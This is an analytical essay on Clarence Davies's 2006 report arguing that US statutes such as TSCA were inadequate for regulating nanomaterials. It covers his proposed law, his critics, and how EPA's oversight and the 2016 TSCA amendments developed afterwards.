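# Clarence Davies's Managing the Effects of Nanotechnology (2006) and the argument that statutes lag behind technology

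## Why Davies judged existing law inadequate for nanomaterials

In *Managing the Effects of Nanotechnology* (2006), the American political scientist J. Clarence Davies examined whether the United States could control the risks of nanomaterials with existing laws. He reviewed each of the main federal health and environmental statutes and concluded that they offered "a very weak basis" for protecting the public. He also sketched a new law requiring manufacturers to show that their products were safe. The report makes a detailed case for the common claim that statutes lag behind the technologies they govern.

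Nanomaterials are engineered to have features of roughly 1 to 100 nanometres. A nanometre is a billionth of a metre, and a human hair is about 80,000 nanometres wide. At this scale a substance can behave differently than it does in bulk. An electrical conductor may become an insulator, and gold particles may be red, yellow or blue depending on their size and shape, as the Congressional Research Service noted in *Engineered Nanoscale Materials and Derivative Products* (2008). Carbon nanotubes, tiny cylinders of carbon atoms, are among the best-known nanomaterials. A survey Davies cited in early 2006 found about 80 consumer products that used nanotechnology and more than 600 raw materials, components and pieces of industrial equipment. Research on what the particles did in the body had barely begun.

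Davies wrote the original version of the most important of the statutes, the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) of 1976, while on the staff of President Nixon's Council on Environmental Quality. TSCA is the main US law on industrial chemicals. He also co-wrote the 1970 plan that created the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which administers TSCA, and ran the agency's policy office under the first President Bush. In 2005 the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies, which the Wilson Center and the Pew Charitable Trusts had launched that April, asked him to examine how well the regulatory system suited nanotechnology. It published his findings on 11 January 2006 as its second report, PEN 2.

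In the preface, Davies wrote that he had assumed existing authority would be enough, but that the peculiarities of nanotechnology and the weaknesses of the statutes changed his mind. He wrote there that a new law "is needed", but in the executive summary that it "may be required". He called the paper a policy analysis meant "to inform, not persuade". The publicity was less reserved, and Pew Charitable Trusts' *Former EPA Official Says New Oversight and Resources Needed for Nanotechnology* (2006) presented the report as a call for a new approach.

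Five weeks later Davies was firmer. At a hearing on 15 February 2006, recorded in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Developments in Nanotechnology* (2011), he testified that the existing structure was not adequate and that "no amount of coordination or patching will fix this problem." Even so, he asked only that people start thinking about a new law. When a senator later sent him a written question, he replied with 15 steps that Congress could take at once. They included amendments to TSCA and to cosmetics law, but not a separate nanotechnology statute.

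### A carbon nanotube under TSCA

TSCA covers chemicals that fall outside more specific laws, so it excludes pesticides, drugs, cosmetics, food and medical devices. In 2006, ten years before Congress heavily amended the law, a company's obligations depended largely on whether a chemical was on EPA's Inventory of substances in commerce. The Inventory had about 83,000 entries by early 2007, according to Bergeson and Plamondon's *TSCA and Engineered Nanoscale Substances* (2007), and most had been added around 1979 without any safety review. A company could make a listed chemical freely unless EPA had written a rule about it. To make an unlisted one, the company had to send EPA a premanufacture notice with any safety data it possessed, but it did not have to run tests. It could begin production after 90 days, or up to 180 if EPA extended the review, unless the agency took action.

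A company that wanted to make carbon nanotubes therefore had to know whether they were a new chemical. TSCA defines a chemical substance by its "particular molecular identity", and carbon was already on the Inventory. Environmental Defense, an advocacy group, argued that a nanoscale version of a listed substance was new unless its properties were demonstrably identical to those of the ordinary form. The American Chemistry Council's nanotechnology panel answered that the definition mentions molecular identity but not physical properties, so the nanoscale version was an existing chemical. EPA's past practice partly supported both sides. The Inventory has separate entries for carbon, diamond and graphite, all pure carbon. Yet in 1993 the agency refused to treat different physical forms of silica as separate substances, because their composition was the same.

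In October 2005 EPA approved a carbon nanotube under an exemption for new chemicals with low release and low exposure. According to the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies' *Getting Nanotech Right* (2006), it was the first new chemical the agency had specifically identified as "nano". Bergeson and Plamondon inferred that EPA had found the nanotube different enough in structure from listed carbon to count as new. But the approval did not set a general rule, and in March 2007 the two were still waiting for guidance on which nanomaterials count as new chemicals.

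Davies saw a harder problem further down the supply chain. Another firm might set the tubes in resin or combine them with a textile, and the exposure and toxicity would then depend on the finished structure. EPA could not predict either from the bare tube. It could learn more once the tubes were part of the larger structure, but by then they might have lost the molecular identity that brought them under TSCA, and EPA might have no jurisdiction. Davies thought labels and tracking along the supply chain were a partial remedy.

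If EPA decided that the tube was an existing chemical, it could still write a significant new use rule, which requires makers to notify the agency much as they would for a new chemical. Writing a separate rule for each nanomaterial would have taken far too long, but TSCA let EPA act on whole categories of chemicals with similar physical properties, and Davies thought that small size would probably qualify. Bergeson and Plamondon emphasized this route more than he did. EPA had issued over 700 such rules and had treated 88 perfluoroalkyl sulfonates, a family of fluorine compounds, as a category. To issue a rule, it only had to consider relevant factors, such as the expected volume and any change in human exposure, without first finding that the chemical was harmful.

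Bergeson and Plamondon also corrected Davies, who had written as if every TSCA rule had to survive court review for "substantial evidence", a demanding standard. Courts reviewed new use rules only under the "arbitrary and capricious" test, which gives an agency much more room. But nobody had worked out how to define the category. A size limit was easy to write, but Bergeson and Plamondon admitted that it was "far less clear" how EPA would identify the particles that deserved concern.

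Davies also overstated the effect of the low-volume exemption. This EPA regulation excused new chemicals from the full notice if annual output was 10,000 kilograms or less, and he thought it would exclude almost every nanomaterial from review. But a company had to apply for the exemption and EPA had to approve it, although production could also begin if the review period ended without a response from the agency. The nanotube that EPA cleared in 2005 had started as a low-volume application. EPA therefore still learned of nanomaterials under the exemption, but because the limit was set in kilograms, nearly all of them could qualify for a lighter review.

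When a company's notice for a new chemical contained no toxicity data, section 5(e) of TSCA let EPA restrict or prohibit the chemical while waiting for better information. But the agency also had to find that the chemical "may present an unreasonable risk". Davies called this "the epitome of a 'Catch 22'", since evidence of risk was what EPA lacked. EPA could instead show that the company would make the chemical in substantial quantities, with substantial release or significant human exposure. Most new chemicals start out in small volumes, so this ground was rarely available. Davies concluded that the law discouraged manufacturers from testing their products, because the results might give EPA a reason to act.

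EPA could sometimes restrict a new chemical before it had data on that chemical. In the early 1980s it feared that all acrylates, a class of chemicals used in industrial coatings, might cause cancer. It placed new ones under section 5(e) consent orders, in which the manufacturer accepts restrictions while data are pending. The restrictions made the products harder to sell, so the manufacturers formed a panel and ran a testing programme. By the mid-1990s the results had shown that EPA could not assume a new acrylate to be a carcinogen, and the agency withdrew its proposed rule for the whole class. In Bergeson and Plamondon's account, the episode shows that EPA could base a "may present" finding on a suspicion about related chemicals. This approach was harder to apply to nanotubes, which in 2006 had few well-studied relatives. The episode also supports Davies's broader point that regulation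 can itself produce safety information.

EPA's strongest power over a chemical already on the market was section 6, which allowed measures ranging from a required label to a ban. To use it, EPA had to find an unreasonable risk, choose the "least burdensome" adequate measure and support the rule with substantial evidence. Davies used asbestos to show how badly this process could go. EPA began proceedings in 1979, reviewed more than a hundred studies, and in 1989 issued a rule to ban most asbestos products in three stages. It estimated that the rule would save 202 lives, or 148 if it discounted future benefits, at a cost of roughly $450 million to $800 million.

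In *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), the Fifth Circuit struck down EPA's asbestos rule and sent it back to the agency. The judges accepted that EPA could use TSCA against a hazard found in many industries, but objected that it had compared only two situations, one with no further regulation under TSCA and one with no asbestos manufacture. They read "least burdensome" to mean that the agency had to start with the mildest option and assess the costs and benefits of each step before reaching a ban. They also faulted EPA for refusing to weigh the dangers of substitutes, some of them known carcinogens, and for counting lives saved only up to 2000. By EPA's figures, the ban on asbestos pipe would save about three lives, at $43 million to $76 million each.

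After the ruling, the Act was long considered a dead letter, as Rothschild (2024) recounts, and EPA did not try again to prohibit the use of a chemical under TSCA in the fifteen years before Davies's report. If ten years of work on asbestos could not support a ban, EPA had little prospect of defending one on nanotubes, whose toxicity researchers had only begun to study.

### Weight and surface

The low-volume exemption and the "substantial quantities" test both depend on how much of a chemical a company makes, which is reasonable if danger rises with weight. Davies doubted that it did for nanomaterials, because early research suggested that their toxicity was more closely related to surface area.

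Some arithmetic shows how far the two measures can drift apart. It is an illustration, not a calculation of Davies's. A sphere of diameter d has a surface of πd² and a volume of πd³/6. If its density is ρ, its mass is ρπd³/6, and dividing surface by mass gives

surface per unit mass = 6/(ρd).

Halving the diameter therefore doubles the surface of each kilogram. Going from 10 micrometres to 10 nanometres multiplies it by a thousand, so 10 kilograms of 10-nanometre particles has the same total surface as 10,000 kilograms of 10-micrometre particles of the same material. At twice the density of water, that is about three square kilometres. A company could make a thousandth of the low-volume limit and still produce as much particle surface as a maker of coarse powder right at the limit. (Nanotubes are not spheres, but for a long solid rod the 6 merely becomes a 4.)

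Surface area was a suspected indicator of toxicity, but the evidence was thin. The Congressional Research Service wrote in 2008 that a high ratio of surface to mass "might amplify" a particle's toxicity. Some studies reported by EPA found that nanoparticles were generally, but not always, more toxic than larger particles of the same composition. Scientists could sometimes make a toxic nanoparticle harmless by changing its surface chemistry, and toxicity researchers had not settled which properties mattered most. Weight was a doubtful measure to regulate by, but nobody had a proven replacement.

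### The other statutes

Davies was more positive about the law on drugs and medical devices. Under the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a manufacturer has to prove these products safe before the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets them onto the market, and he thought this process worked reasonably well and could handle nanomaterials. The same Act also covers cosmetics, which he described as "essentially unregulated", and some face creams and lotions on sale at the time contained nanomaterials. In 2006 cosmetics makers did not have to register with the FDA, file data on their ingredients or report injuries. If the agency discovered a harmful product, it could not order a recall and had to ask the Justice Department to go to court.

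Davies considered workplace safety law broad enough, but the Occupational Safety and Health Administration lacked the staff to enforce it. The agency had 2,950 employees in 1980 and 2,208 in 2005, although the economy it had to inspect had grown. The Consumer Product Safety Commission had shrunk from about 900 employees to 446 over roughly the same period. Davies told the news agency UPI that "four hundred or so is not enough to answer the mail" (*Nano World*, 2006).

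The main statutes on air, water and waste work mainly through standards and permits, which are of little use if inspectors cannot detect the pollutant. Detecting nanomaterials took sophisticated laboratory equipment, and there was no agreed best technology for filtering them out. The problem of weight arose again with the closest existing rule, the Clean Air Act standard for particles under 2.5 micrometres. A 2.5-micrometre particle weighs as much as 15,625 particles of 100 nanometres and equal density, so the larger particles would dominate the measurement in any mixed sample.

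In his Senate testimony, Davies sorted these problems into three types: gaps in statutory authority, inadequate resources, and a poor fit between the programmes and the characteristics of nanotechnology. Only the poor fit comes from the technology being new. Cosmetics law was as weak for ordinary lipstick as for nanoparticle creams. The shortage of workplace inspectors affected every hazard. EPA failed the "least burdensome" test over asbestos, an old material. The problem with Section 5(e) could arise with any untested chemical, but it is worse for nanomaterials, on which there is little data. The problems specific to nanotechnology are narrower: a definition based on molecular identity, thresholds set in kilograms, and permits for particles that inspectors could not detect.

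Many of the problems Davies found were old weaknesses in the law that nanotechnology had exposed, and Congress could have fixed most of them at any time since the 1970s. This weakens the report as evidence that law lags behind technology. Davies also argued that regulators of nanotechnology would always be working with outdated information, because data on its effects would trail behind commercial use. But that difficulty would affect any statute, including the one he proposed, and he told UPI that whatever the government put in place would become obsolete "pretty fast".

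### The case that existing authority sufficed

In 2006 the federal government held that its agencies had the powers they needed. Clayton Teague, director of the National Nanotechnology Coordination Office, told *Chemical & Engineering News* that until scientifically validated information showed significant inadequacies in existing authority, more regulation "would just be unnecessarily burdensome". Davies quoted the remark in his Senate Commerce Committee testimony and called it misleading. He said that waiting for more information is reasonable in science, but in policy it is a decision, in this case to let people be exposed to products that no one in government has reviewed.

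Teague's demand treats two questions as one. Toxicologists have to determine whether nanotubes damage lungs, but whether EPA could act if they did depends on the statute and the court decisions, which Davies had already read. The demand is also circular in the same way as section 5(e), because the government would need the information before it could require anyone to produce it. Public research was unlikely to provide that information quickly. Senator Daniel Inouye noted at the hearing that only $39 million of the government's $1.3 billion a year for nanotechnology went to environmental, health and safety work.

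Bergeson and Plamondon offered a better defence because they argued from the text of TSCA. Bergeson was outside counsel to the American Chemistry Council's nanotechnology panel, but the argument does not depend on her role. They held that EPA had "robust authority", chiefly through significant new use rules, and cited a 2006 review by the American Bar Association's environmental section that had reached much the same view. They also pointed to section 8(e), which requires a company to tell EPA promptly when it learns that a chemical poses a substantial risk. DuPont had filed such a report in 2003 on a study of lung toxicity in rats given single-walled carbon nanotubes. This softens Davies's claim that TSCA discouraged safety information, but the incentive he described remains, because a company that does not run a study has no results to report.

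Davies overstated his case about what EPA could legally demand from makers of new nanomaterials, and his critics had the stronger argument there. Their argument was weaker for materials already in use. They conceded that EPA's burden under section 6 was "considerably heavier" and that the least burdensome test had caused it trouble when it tried to ban a substance. They also said little about staff, and one of their own examples supports Davies's concern about staffing. To show that EPA's scrutiny was serious, they reported that the exemption for a single carbon nanotube had taken about a year to review and had probably consumed considerable resources. Davies expected many nanotechnology products in the coming years, and he had already written that the toxic substances office had too few people to do what the law required.

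## The law Davies outlined and the alternatives he weighed

Congress could amend the existing statutes one by one to fix the weaknesses Davies had found, or it could pass a new law for nanotechnology alone. Davies thought both were close to impossible in the politics of 2006, but that a new law would be easier to draft and enact. An accident, a patchwork of state and local rules, or pressure from insurers worried about their customers' liability might make legislation possible. The industry might also want a law to reassure the public. Davies outlined a new law partly because he thought discussing a concrete proposal would help people agree on what to do.

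### The four stages

The law would regulate products rather than pollution, because it would probably be too late to act once nanomaterials had reached the environment. Manufacturers would have to show that a product was safe before selling it. Davies divided the process into four stages. EPA would set ground rules, the manufacturer would submit a "sustainability plan", EPA would review that plan, and a follow-up stage would deal with anything discovered later.

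The law's ground rules would address coverage, testing and reporting. The law would cover products containing nanomaterials, since the risk of a nanotube depends on what a manufacturer does with it. Davies included cosmetics but left out drugs, biologics (medicines derived from living organisms), medical devices, food additives, pesticides and nuclear materials, which he thought other laws covered adequately. Raw nanomaterials would carry a label stating that EPA had to register and review any product made with them, so a textile firm that bought nanotubes would learn of its obligation.

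Products already on sale would not need a review, because reviewing them would have overwhelmed both EPA and the manufacturers. EPA could still restrict any that proved harmful. This was a large concession, because the face creams Davies complained about in 2006 would have stayed on sale, perhaps with a label saying the government had not reviewed them.

Davies also expected to exempt whole classes of new products, perhaps 80 or 90 percent of the total, to keep the workload manageable. If another 680 products came along, about as many as the survey he cited had found, EPA would still have to review between 68 and 136 of them, and it had spent about a year on a single nanotube. Yet Davies wrote that it might become possible to exempt classes of products as more was learned about them. He did not resolve the difficulty that EPA would need the exemptions most in the early years, when it had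 the least evidence for granting them.

Testing would follow a decision tree, in which the type of product and the results of earlier tests determined what the manufacturer had to do next. European law at the time required more tests for chemicals produced in larger volumes, but Davies thought volume was a poor guide for nanomaterials.

In the second stage, the manufacturer would send EPA a sustainability plan with six components:

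1. a life cycle analysis of the material or product
2. test results
3. proposals for future reporting
4. proposed labelling
5. proposed restrictions on the product, if any
6. an explanation of why any risk was acceptable

EPA would then review the plan and approve it, approve it with changes or reject it. The test was whether the product would create an "unacceptable risk". Davies considered this no more or less strict than the "unreasonable risk" in TSCA, but he chose a new phrase in the hope of a more flexible definition. He offered three readings, which Congress could combine:

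- The manufacturer might have to show that reasonable precautions would prevent the likely harms, or that any damage would be very small.
- EPA might make a rough comparison of costs and benefits, so that a cure for cancer could carry some risk of death in unusual cases.
- EPA might accept a risky product that clearly replaced something worse.

These readings can give different answers. A nanotube coating might irritate the lungs of the workers who spray it but replace a solvent that damages their livers. The coating fails the first reading unless masks or ventilation prevent the irritation. Whether it passes the second depends on how useful it is, and it passes the third if the liver damage is clearly worse than the irritation. Davies wrote that the law would have to define the term "with great care", but he left the choice open.

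The follow-up stage would deal with new uses of a product and require more tests if new evidence emerged. Davies said little about how courts should review EPA's decisions, beyond calling for a balance between effective enforcement and the rights of companies and the public. This gap is surprising, given the court ruling against EPA's asbestos ban. The new law would partly fill it by shifting the burden of proof. EPA had to justify the asbestos ban with its own evidence, whereas a company refused approval under the new law would have to defend its evidence of safety.

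### What separates the design from TSCA

Davies wrote that two changes to his proposed law would together make it look much like TSCA, with many of the same weaknesses. One was to make the government prove that a product posed an unacceptable risk. The other was to limit the government's review to a fixed period, such as 90 days, after which the company could sell the product unless the government took legal action.

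The two designs differ most when nobody knows whether a product is safe. Under TSCA a company could go ahead once the review period ended, but under Davies's law it would have to wait until it had produced the data. Davies conceded that putting the burden on the government was more consistent with much of American law, but he thought it would remove any incentive for manufacturers to study their own products.

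Davies's design would delay products. Public comment alone would take at least 60 or 90 days, and a hearing or consultation with other countries would take longer. With no deadline, an understaffed agency could hold up a harmless product indefinitely. Davies warned that delay "could be deadly to small firms with little start-up capital", but argued that most nanotechnology start-ups planned to work with large companies rather than sell their own products, and that the government could give small firms templates and technical help. EPA could also move faster on products with major health or environmental benefits, though none of these measures would give the agency more reviewers.

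### The alternatives

The most modest alternative was to coordinate existing laws, as the White House had done for biotechnology in June 1986. Its framework divided responsibility among six agencies and named a lead agency where several could regulate the same product. Davies noted that people had disputed the framework's adequacy from the beginning. Official policy was to treat genetically engineered products like similar conventional ones, but a 2004 review found that agencies treated them differently, partly because the products did not fit the old legal categories. Nanotechnology probably covered a wider range of products than biotechnology. Dividing up the work would also achieve little if each agency kept treating nanotubes as small amounts of ordinary carbon.

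Congress could instead amend the existing laws to cover nanomaterials explicitly. This would avoid a lot of litigation, but the amendments would have to pass many committees. Drafters would still have to decide whom to regulate when one firm made nanotubes and another put them in a textile. Clear coverage under a weak law would also achieve little, since EPA would still be unable to demand data on risk. Davies thought it "inconceivable" that Congress would fix such weaknesses in the political climate of the time. His preference for a new law depended heavily on this guess, which is the weakest part of his comparison because a new law would need votes from the same Congress. Its drafters would also have to decide whom to regulate.

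EPA had proposed a voluntary programme in September 2005. Producers would choose which materials to report on and send in what they knew about hazards, exposure and safe handling. They would have to generate new data only if basic facts such as surface area or chemical composition were missing. A smaller "in-depth" programme would ask for enough information to assess the risks fully. Davies thought companies might join because they feared a public backlash and heavier regulation. But he recalled that in an earlier EPA scheme, the 33–50 programme, many companies had cut toxic air emissions voluntarily when the Clean Air Act was almost certain to require the cuts within a few years. Nanotechnology companies faced no comparable legal requirement. He expected the new programme to miss "large firms with small consciences" and small firms with risky products.

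At the other extreme, the ETC Group, a Canadian organisation, had called in 2002 for a moratorium on the commercial production of new nanomaterials. Davies knew of no other organisation that wanted a ban. Britain's Royal Society had made narrower recommendations in 2004, to avoid releasing manufactured nanoparticles as far as possible and not to use free particles to clean up pollution until researchers knew more. Davies thought the case for a ban depended on weighing the technology's benefits against the likelihood and severity of harm. He wrote that most knowledgeable observers expected the benefits to be greater.

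He treated labelling as a supplement. Labels could tell manufacturers what their suppliers had sold them, but the limited evidence suggested that they often had little effect on what consumers bought. State governments could at least collect data on uses and effects, but the industry was concentrated in fewer than a dozen states, and states were competing fiercely to attract more of it. Davies (2007), in *EPA and Nanotechnology*, described a local exception in Berkeley, California, which had begun to require facilities to disclose what they knew about the toxicity of their nanoparticles and how they would handle them safely. He thought Berkeley was unusual, but industry might come to prefer a national law if many places passed inconsistent rules.

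### Supporting institutions

Davies's 2006 report also proposed institutions to supply the knowledge that any of these approaches would need. An international council under the OECD, the organisation of mostly wealthy industrial countries, would be open to non-member countries. It would share research on health and environmental effects, make non-binding recommendations and evaluate each government's actions. EPA and other agencies would set up forecasting offices, and the government would fund university centres to improve forecasting methods. Congress would rebuild the capacity to assess technology that it lost in 1995, when it abolished its Office of Technology Assessment to save $22 million a year.

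Davies wanted far more money for research on adverse effects. Industry, environmental and research organisations told a House committee in November 2005 that the government should spend at least $100 million a year, more than three times what it was spending. The Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies counted only $6 million of federal research as highly relevant to the risks of engineered nanomaterials. Davies also wanted better forms of public participation than hearings "where nobody listens", because deciding which risks to accept involves values as well as science.

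### Objections in 2006

At the Senate Commerce Committee hearing in February 2006, Todd Hylton, a physicist at the contractor Science Applications International Corporation, doubted that one law could address all the risks of nanotechnology. He suggested that experts identify the areas likely to cause problems, such as cosmetics, and address them "one by one", since each would need a different approach. Alan Gotcher, the head of Altair Nanotechnologies, criticised Davies's report by name and warned against a "one-size-fits-all" approach. He argued that nanotubes that resembled asbestos were a poor guide to other nanomaterials.

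Davies's outline was less uniform than these critics suggested. It provided for different tests for different products and would exempt most of them. Gotcher himself wanted a single body that worked like the FDA, with one point of contact for companies, which was fairly close to Davies's idea. Hylton's objection is harder to answer. His approach does not need a legal definition that covers everything from tennis balls to face cream, and two of the steps Davies later sent the committee, on cosmetics law and TSCA, were similarly targeted changes. But experts can find the problems only if someone has produced the data, and Hylton did not say who would have to do that.

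Senator John Ensign repeated a thought experiment about the Wright brothers. A workplace safety inspector who saw their plan to send people into the air might have stopped it, and then nobody would have flown. He added that heavy regulation could drive research to China or India, and that Congress's slowness was sometimes beneficial. Davies replied that a product that harmed people or the environment would not remain competitive for long. The Wright brothers analogy fits his proposal badly, because they were experimenting and knew the danger, while Davies wanted to review finished products whose buyers did not know the risks. Ensign had a better point about delay, since a slow review could keep a useful product from the people it would help.

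Two analysts raised similar concerns in *Nano World*. Sonia Arrison of the Pacific Research Institute, a public-policy think tank, said that new regulations "would be a disaster at this point" and favoured modest regulation and self-regulation. Matthew Nordan of the analyst firm Lux Research thought a new law might be onerous and premature. He said that findings on fullerenes (hollow carbon molecules) ranged "from highly dangerous to probably benign".

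Davies replied that waiting would prolong exposure and that regulation could itself produce information. He told the Senate Commerce Committee that even discussing the shape of a law would help, because it would show researchers which data regulators needed. This answers the complaint that too little was known, but not Nordan's point that the existing results conflicted. Davies himself noted in his written testimony that conventional toxicity tests did not seem to work well on materials such as carbon nanotubes. A manufacturer cannot prove a product safe until regulators have settled which tests count. Davies returned to the burden of proof in *Nanolessons for Revamping Government Oversight of Technology* (2009), an article in the journal *Issues in Science and Technology*, where he argued that safety is no harder to prove than risk, since the required tests define both. The choice of tests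 is therefore central, and tests for nanomaterials were still missing in 2006.

He also told the senators that the greatest threat to nanotechnology businesses was "not regulation but a collapse in public confidence". If something went wrong, Congress would be pressed to act without time for careful deliberation. He pointed to public resistance to nuclear power and agricultural biotechnology, and to surveys. In one study of 177 people that he cited, 55 percent thought voluntary standards would not be enough, and the most popular way to increase trust was more safety testing before sale. This is evidence that people wanted testing, but not that they would reject the products without it. He also said that most Americans had never heard of nanotechnology.

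Davies had already admitted that any law would soon be obsolete, and he told *Nano World* that he hoped to build in "an ability to adapt fast". His outline did this mainly by letting EPA set definitions, tests and exemptions and revise them without returning to Congress. How well the law kept up with the technology would therefore depend on EPA.

### From a nanotechnology law to a new department

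By May 2007 Davies had loosened the plan. Under what he called "collaborative regulation", it would contain a life cycle analysis, data on toxicity and exposure, and the steps the manufacturer would take to manage the risks. The manufacturer would submit the plan to EPA but would not need its approval. EPA would review it only if a citizen petitioned or if there was reason to suspect harm or faulty information. Davies described nine approaches, including this one, but recommended none of them, because he thought the affected parties had to work out the right mix together. He also suggested a fee set slightly above the cost of the necessary tests, from which EPA would deduct the cost of each test the company reported. If the tests cost $100,000 and the fee were $105,000, a company that reported all of them would owe $5,000.

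In *Nanotechnology Oversight*, an agenda for the next president, Davies (2008) reversed his earlier judgement about Congress and favoured amending TSCA and other existing laws. He wrote that a separate nanotechnology law would be "neater" but would take time and raise formidable disputes over committee jurisdiction. EPA's inability to get adequate risk information also affected all new chemicals, so he saw no sense in solving the problem for nanomaterials alone. His draft amendments would classify a nanomaterial as new if its structure gave it significantly different properties, even if its molecular identity was already on the Inventory. They would also delete the "least burdensome" requirement and the "substantial evidence" standard.

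In *Oversight of Next Generation Nanotechnology*, published in April 2009, Davies (2009) considered future materials that assemble themselves or change in response to heat, light or acidity, so that their risks might change too. He proposed a much larger reform, a Department of Environmental and Consumer Protection, but presented it as a starting point for discussion and still wanted immediate reform of TSCA. As he explained in *Issues in Science and Technology*, the department would merge EPA with five other agencies, including the workplace and consumer safety regulators and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration. It would be a science agency with a strong regulatory component, about 43,500 staff and a budget of roughly $18 billion a year.

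The sustainability plan returned as a requirement for almost every product, whether or not it contained nanomaterials. Manufacturers could demand the plans for the components they bought, which would help with the old problem of tracking nanotubes along a supply chain. The government would sort products into four categories:

| Category | Products | Oversight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low probability of harm (most products) | The manufacturer keeps the plan on file, or is exempt |
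| 2 | Products for which warnings should prevent harm | The manufacturer uses the plan to write a safety data sheet or label |
| 3 | Category 1 or 2 products suspected of harm after going on sale | The government can halt production or distribution during a review |
| 4 | Some probability of harm, possibly including pesticides and fuel additives | The government reviews the product before sale |

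The manufacturer would bear the burden of proof in categories 3 and 4, although the government might first have to show some cause for moving a product into category 3. The categories were a more developed answer to the workload problem than the blanket exemptions of 2006, but they still relied on officials to recognise low-risk products in advance. Davies wanted the department to publish the number of products it should have reviewed but could not, so that any shortage of staff would be visible.

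By then his argument extended beyond nanotechnology. He wrote that the oversight system dated from an age of steam engines and assumed that problems were local and technology changed slowly. He wanted the government to assess the overall effects of technologies while it could still influence them, but not to regulate technologies as such, with a few exceptions such as nuclear power. He expected many of the changes to take a decade or more.

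## What happened to the statutes and the proposal after 2006

Congress has never passed the law Davies sketched, or any other statute specifically on the safety of nanomaterials. EPA's *Control of Nanoscale Materials under the Toxic Substances Control Act*, a web page updated in August 2025, describes only powers under TSCA. The American entry in OECD's *Developments in Delegations on the Safety of Manufactured Nanomaterials and Advanced Materials* (2026), a survey of government activity, also describes only those powers. But Congress rewrote much of TSCA in 2016 and the law on cosmetics in 2022, and EPA has now dealt with nanomaterials for two decades, so many of Davies's claims can be checked.

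### Voluntary reporting

Davies had expected EPA's voluntary programme to miss many of the companies that mattered most. The agency launched it in January 2008 as the Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program and promoted it to more than 150 companies and 11 trade associations. By 8 December 2008, 29 companies and associations had reported on 123 materials, and four companies had joined the in-depth part, which involved developing new test data. Very few submissions contained toxicity studies, according to EPA's *Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program Interim Report* (2009). A similar British scheme had received 11 submissions in a little over two years.

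To find gaps in the submissions, EPA compared them with a commercial database of nanomaterials for sale and with the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies' inventory of consumer products. It concluded that companies had left about 90 percent of the nanomaterials likely to be on the market unreported. The estimate was rough because the two lists included foreign suppliers and some products outside TSCA. The reported share was higher when counted by chemical rather than by material, since one chemical can come in many sizes and shapes. Companies had reported on 28 of the 91 chemicals that EPA thought were in commercial use at the nanoscale, although 13 of those 28 appeared only as research materials.

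EPA still considered the programme successful. In under a year, the agency had learned a good deal about what companies made and how they handled it, and had found several companies that should have filed new-chemical notices for nanotubes and fullerenes. Environmental Defense Fund's *EPA's Voluntary Reporting Program Fails to Deliver Data Needed to Determine Safety* (2009) took its main figure from the same report, said the programme had covered less than 10 percent of more than 1,000 materials, and called it a failure.

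EPA and the Environmental Defense Fund agreed on the numbers but judged the programme by different standards. EPA had set it up to provide a firmer scientific basis for regulation, and by that standard the fund's assessment was more accurate. EPA itself wrote that most companies seemed "not inclined to voluntarily test their nanoscale materials". Richard Denison, a scientist at the fund who had sat on the committee that advised EPA on the programme, wrote that EPA had ignored advice to prepare mandatory reporting rules as a backstop. Davies had made much the same point about the 33–50 programme.

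Davies's prediction about which firms would not take part is harder to check. BASF, Dow and General Electric all did, but EPA could not tell whether participants had reported everything they made.

### Size and molecular identity

In January 2008 EPA also settled when a nanomaterial counts as a new chemical. In *TSCA Inventory Status of Nanoscale Substances* (2008), it kept its traditional test of molecular identity, which depends on the atoms in a substance, the bonds between them and their arrangement in space. Anatase and brookite are both titanium dioxide, but they count as different chemicals because their crystal structures differ. Particles with the same crystal structure count as the same chemical whether they are 10 nanometres across, 20 nanometres across or part of a coarse powder. Nanotubes and fullerenes have their own structures, so they count as new unless they are already on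 the TSCA Inventory. Some nanotube makers remained confused, and in October 2008 EPA published a notice to tell them that their products were not graphite.

The decision gave the chemical industry most of what it wanted. It also meant that once a substance was on the Inventory, its listing covered every particle size. If one company notified EPA of a coarse powder, another could later make the nanoscale version without a new-chemical notice, unless EPA had written a significant new use rule. In his blog post *Double Standard*, Denison called the reasoning "tortuous" and complained that it kept EPA from recognising the physical attributes that make nanomaterials distinctive. He conceded that many of the system's weaknesses were not specific to nanotechnology. Davies was right that the definition fitted nanomaterials badly, and it is still in force.

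Davies was too pessimistic about nanomaterials that counted as new. EPA reviewed almost 300 new-chemical notices for them between January 2005 and mid-2025. It let companies manufacture many of these materials only under consent orders or significant new use rules. The orders and rules typically require protective equipment for workers, forbid releases to surface water or directly to the air, and limit the material to the uses described in the notice. OECD records the reason for these restrictions as "limited data to assess nanomaterials". Davies had thought section 5(e) would leave EPA stuck when it lacked such data.

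By 2009, well before Congress changed the section, EPA was imposing such restrictions and had required some testing, as Bergeson and Plamondon had said it could. In December 2011, the agency's inspector general found that EPA had enough legal authority over nanomaterials but lacked the information and processes to manage their risks effectively.

EPA did not require companies to report nanoscale forms of chemicals already on the Inventory until January 2017, a delay that the Environmental Defense Fund (2017) blamed on opposition from industry and other parts of the federal government. Under the 2017 rule, a company reports once on each material, giving its identity, production volume, uses, likely exposures and any safety data the company already has, but does not have to run tests.

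EPA has received few reports. Its 2020 *Supporting Statement for an Information Collection Request (ICR)* forecast about 285 responses a year, but the 2024 version counted 27 in the three years from September 2020, or nine a year. The 2024 version also said that 37 manufacturers and processors had reported since 2017. By May 2025 EPA had received 90 reports in total, only one of them in the previous 12 months.

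Eight years of compulsory reporting had produced fewer reports than there were materials in the voluntary programme's first year. The comparison is not quite fair, because the voluntary programme accepted nanotubes and research materials, while the 2017 rule exempts some small companies, substances without novel properties and anything EPA has already reviewed as a new chemical since 2005. These exemptions may explain most of the shortfall, but EPA may also have overestimated the size of the industry, or companies may not be complying. The totals are not enough to tell these explanations apart, so EPA still lacks the overview of the market that it set out to get in 2008.

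### The 2016 amendments to TSCA

In 2006 Davies did not expect Congress to repair TSCA, but it eventually did, as the political scientist Christopher Bosso described in *Settling into the midstream* (2016). Democrats tried in 2009 and 2010 with some support from global companies such as DuPont, which already had to comply with stricter European rules. Smaller chemical firms and Republicans in Congress opposed the effort, and it collapsed when Republicans won the House. Both chambers, by then under Republican control, passed bills in 2015 and agreed on a compromise in May 2016.

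Bosso listed the arrival of new nanomaterials among the reasons industry and environmental groups both wanted reform, but it was not the main one. The old law had left tens of thousands of ordinary chemicals on the market without systematic testing, and the amended act has no separate provisions for nanomaterials.

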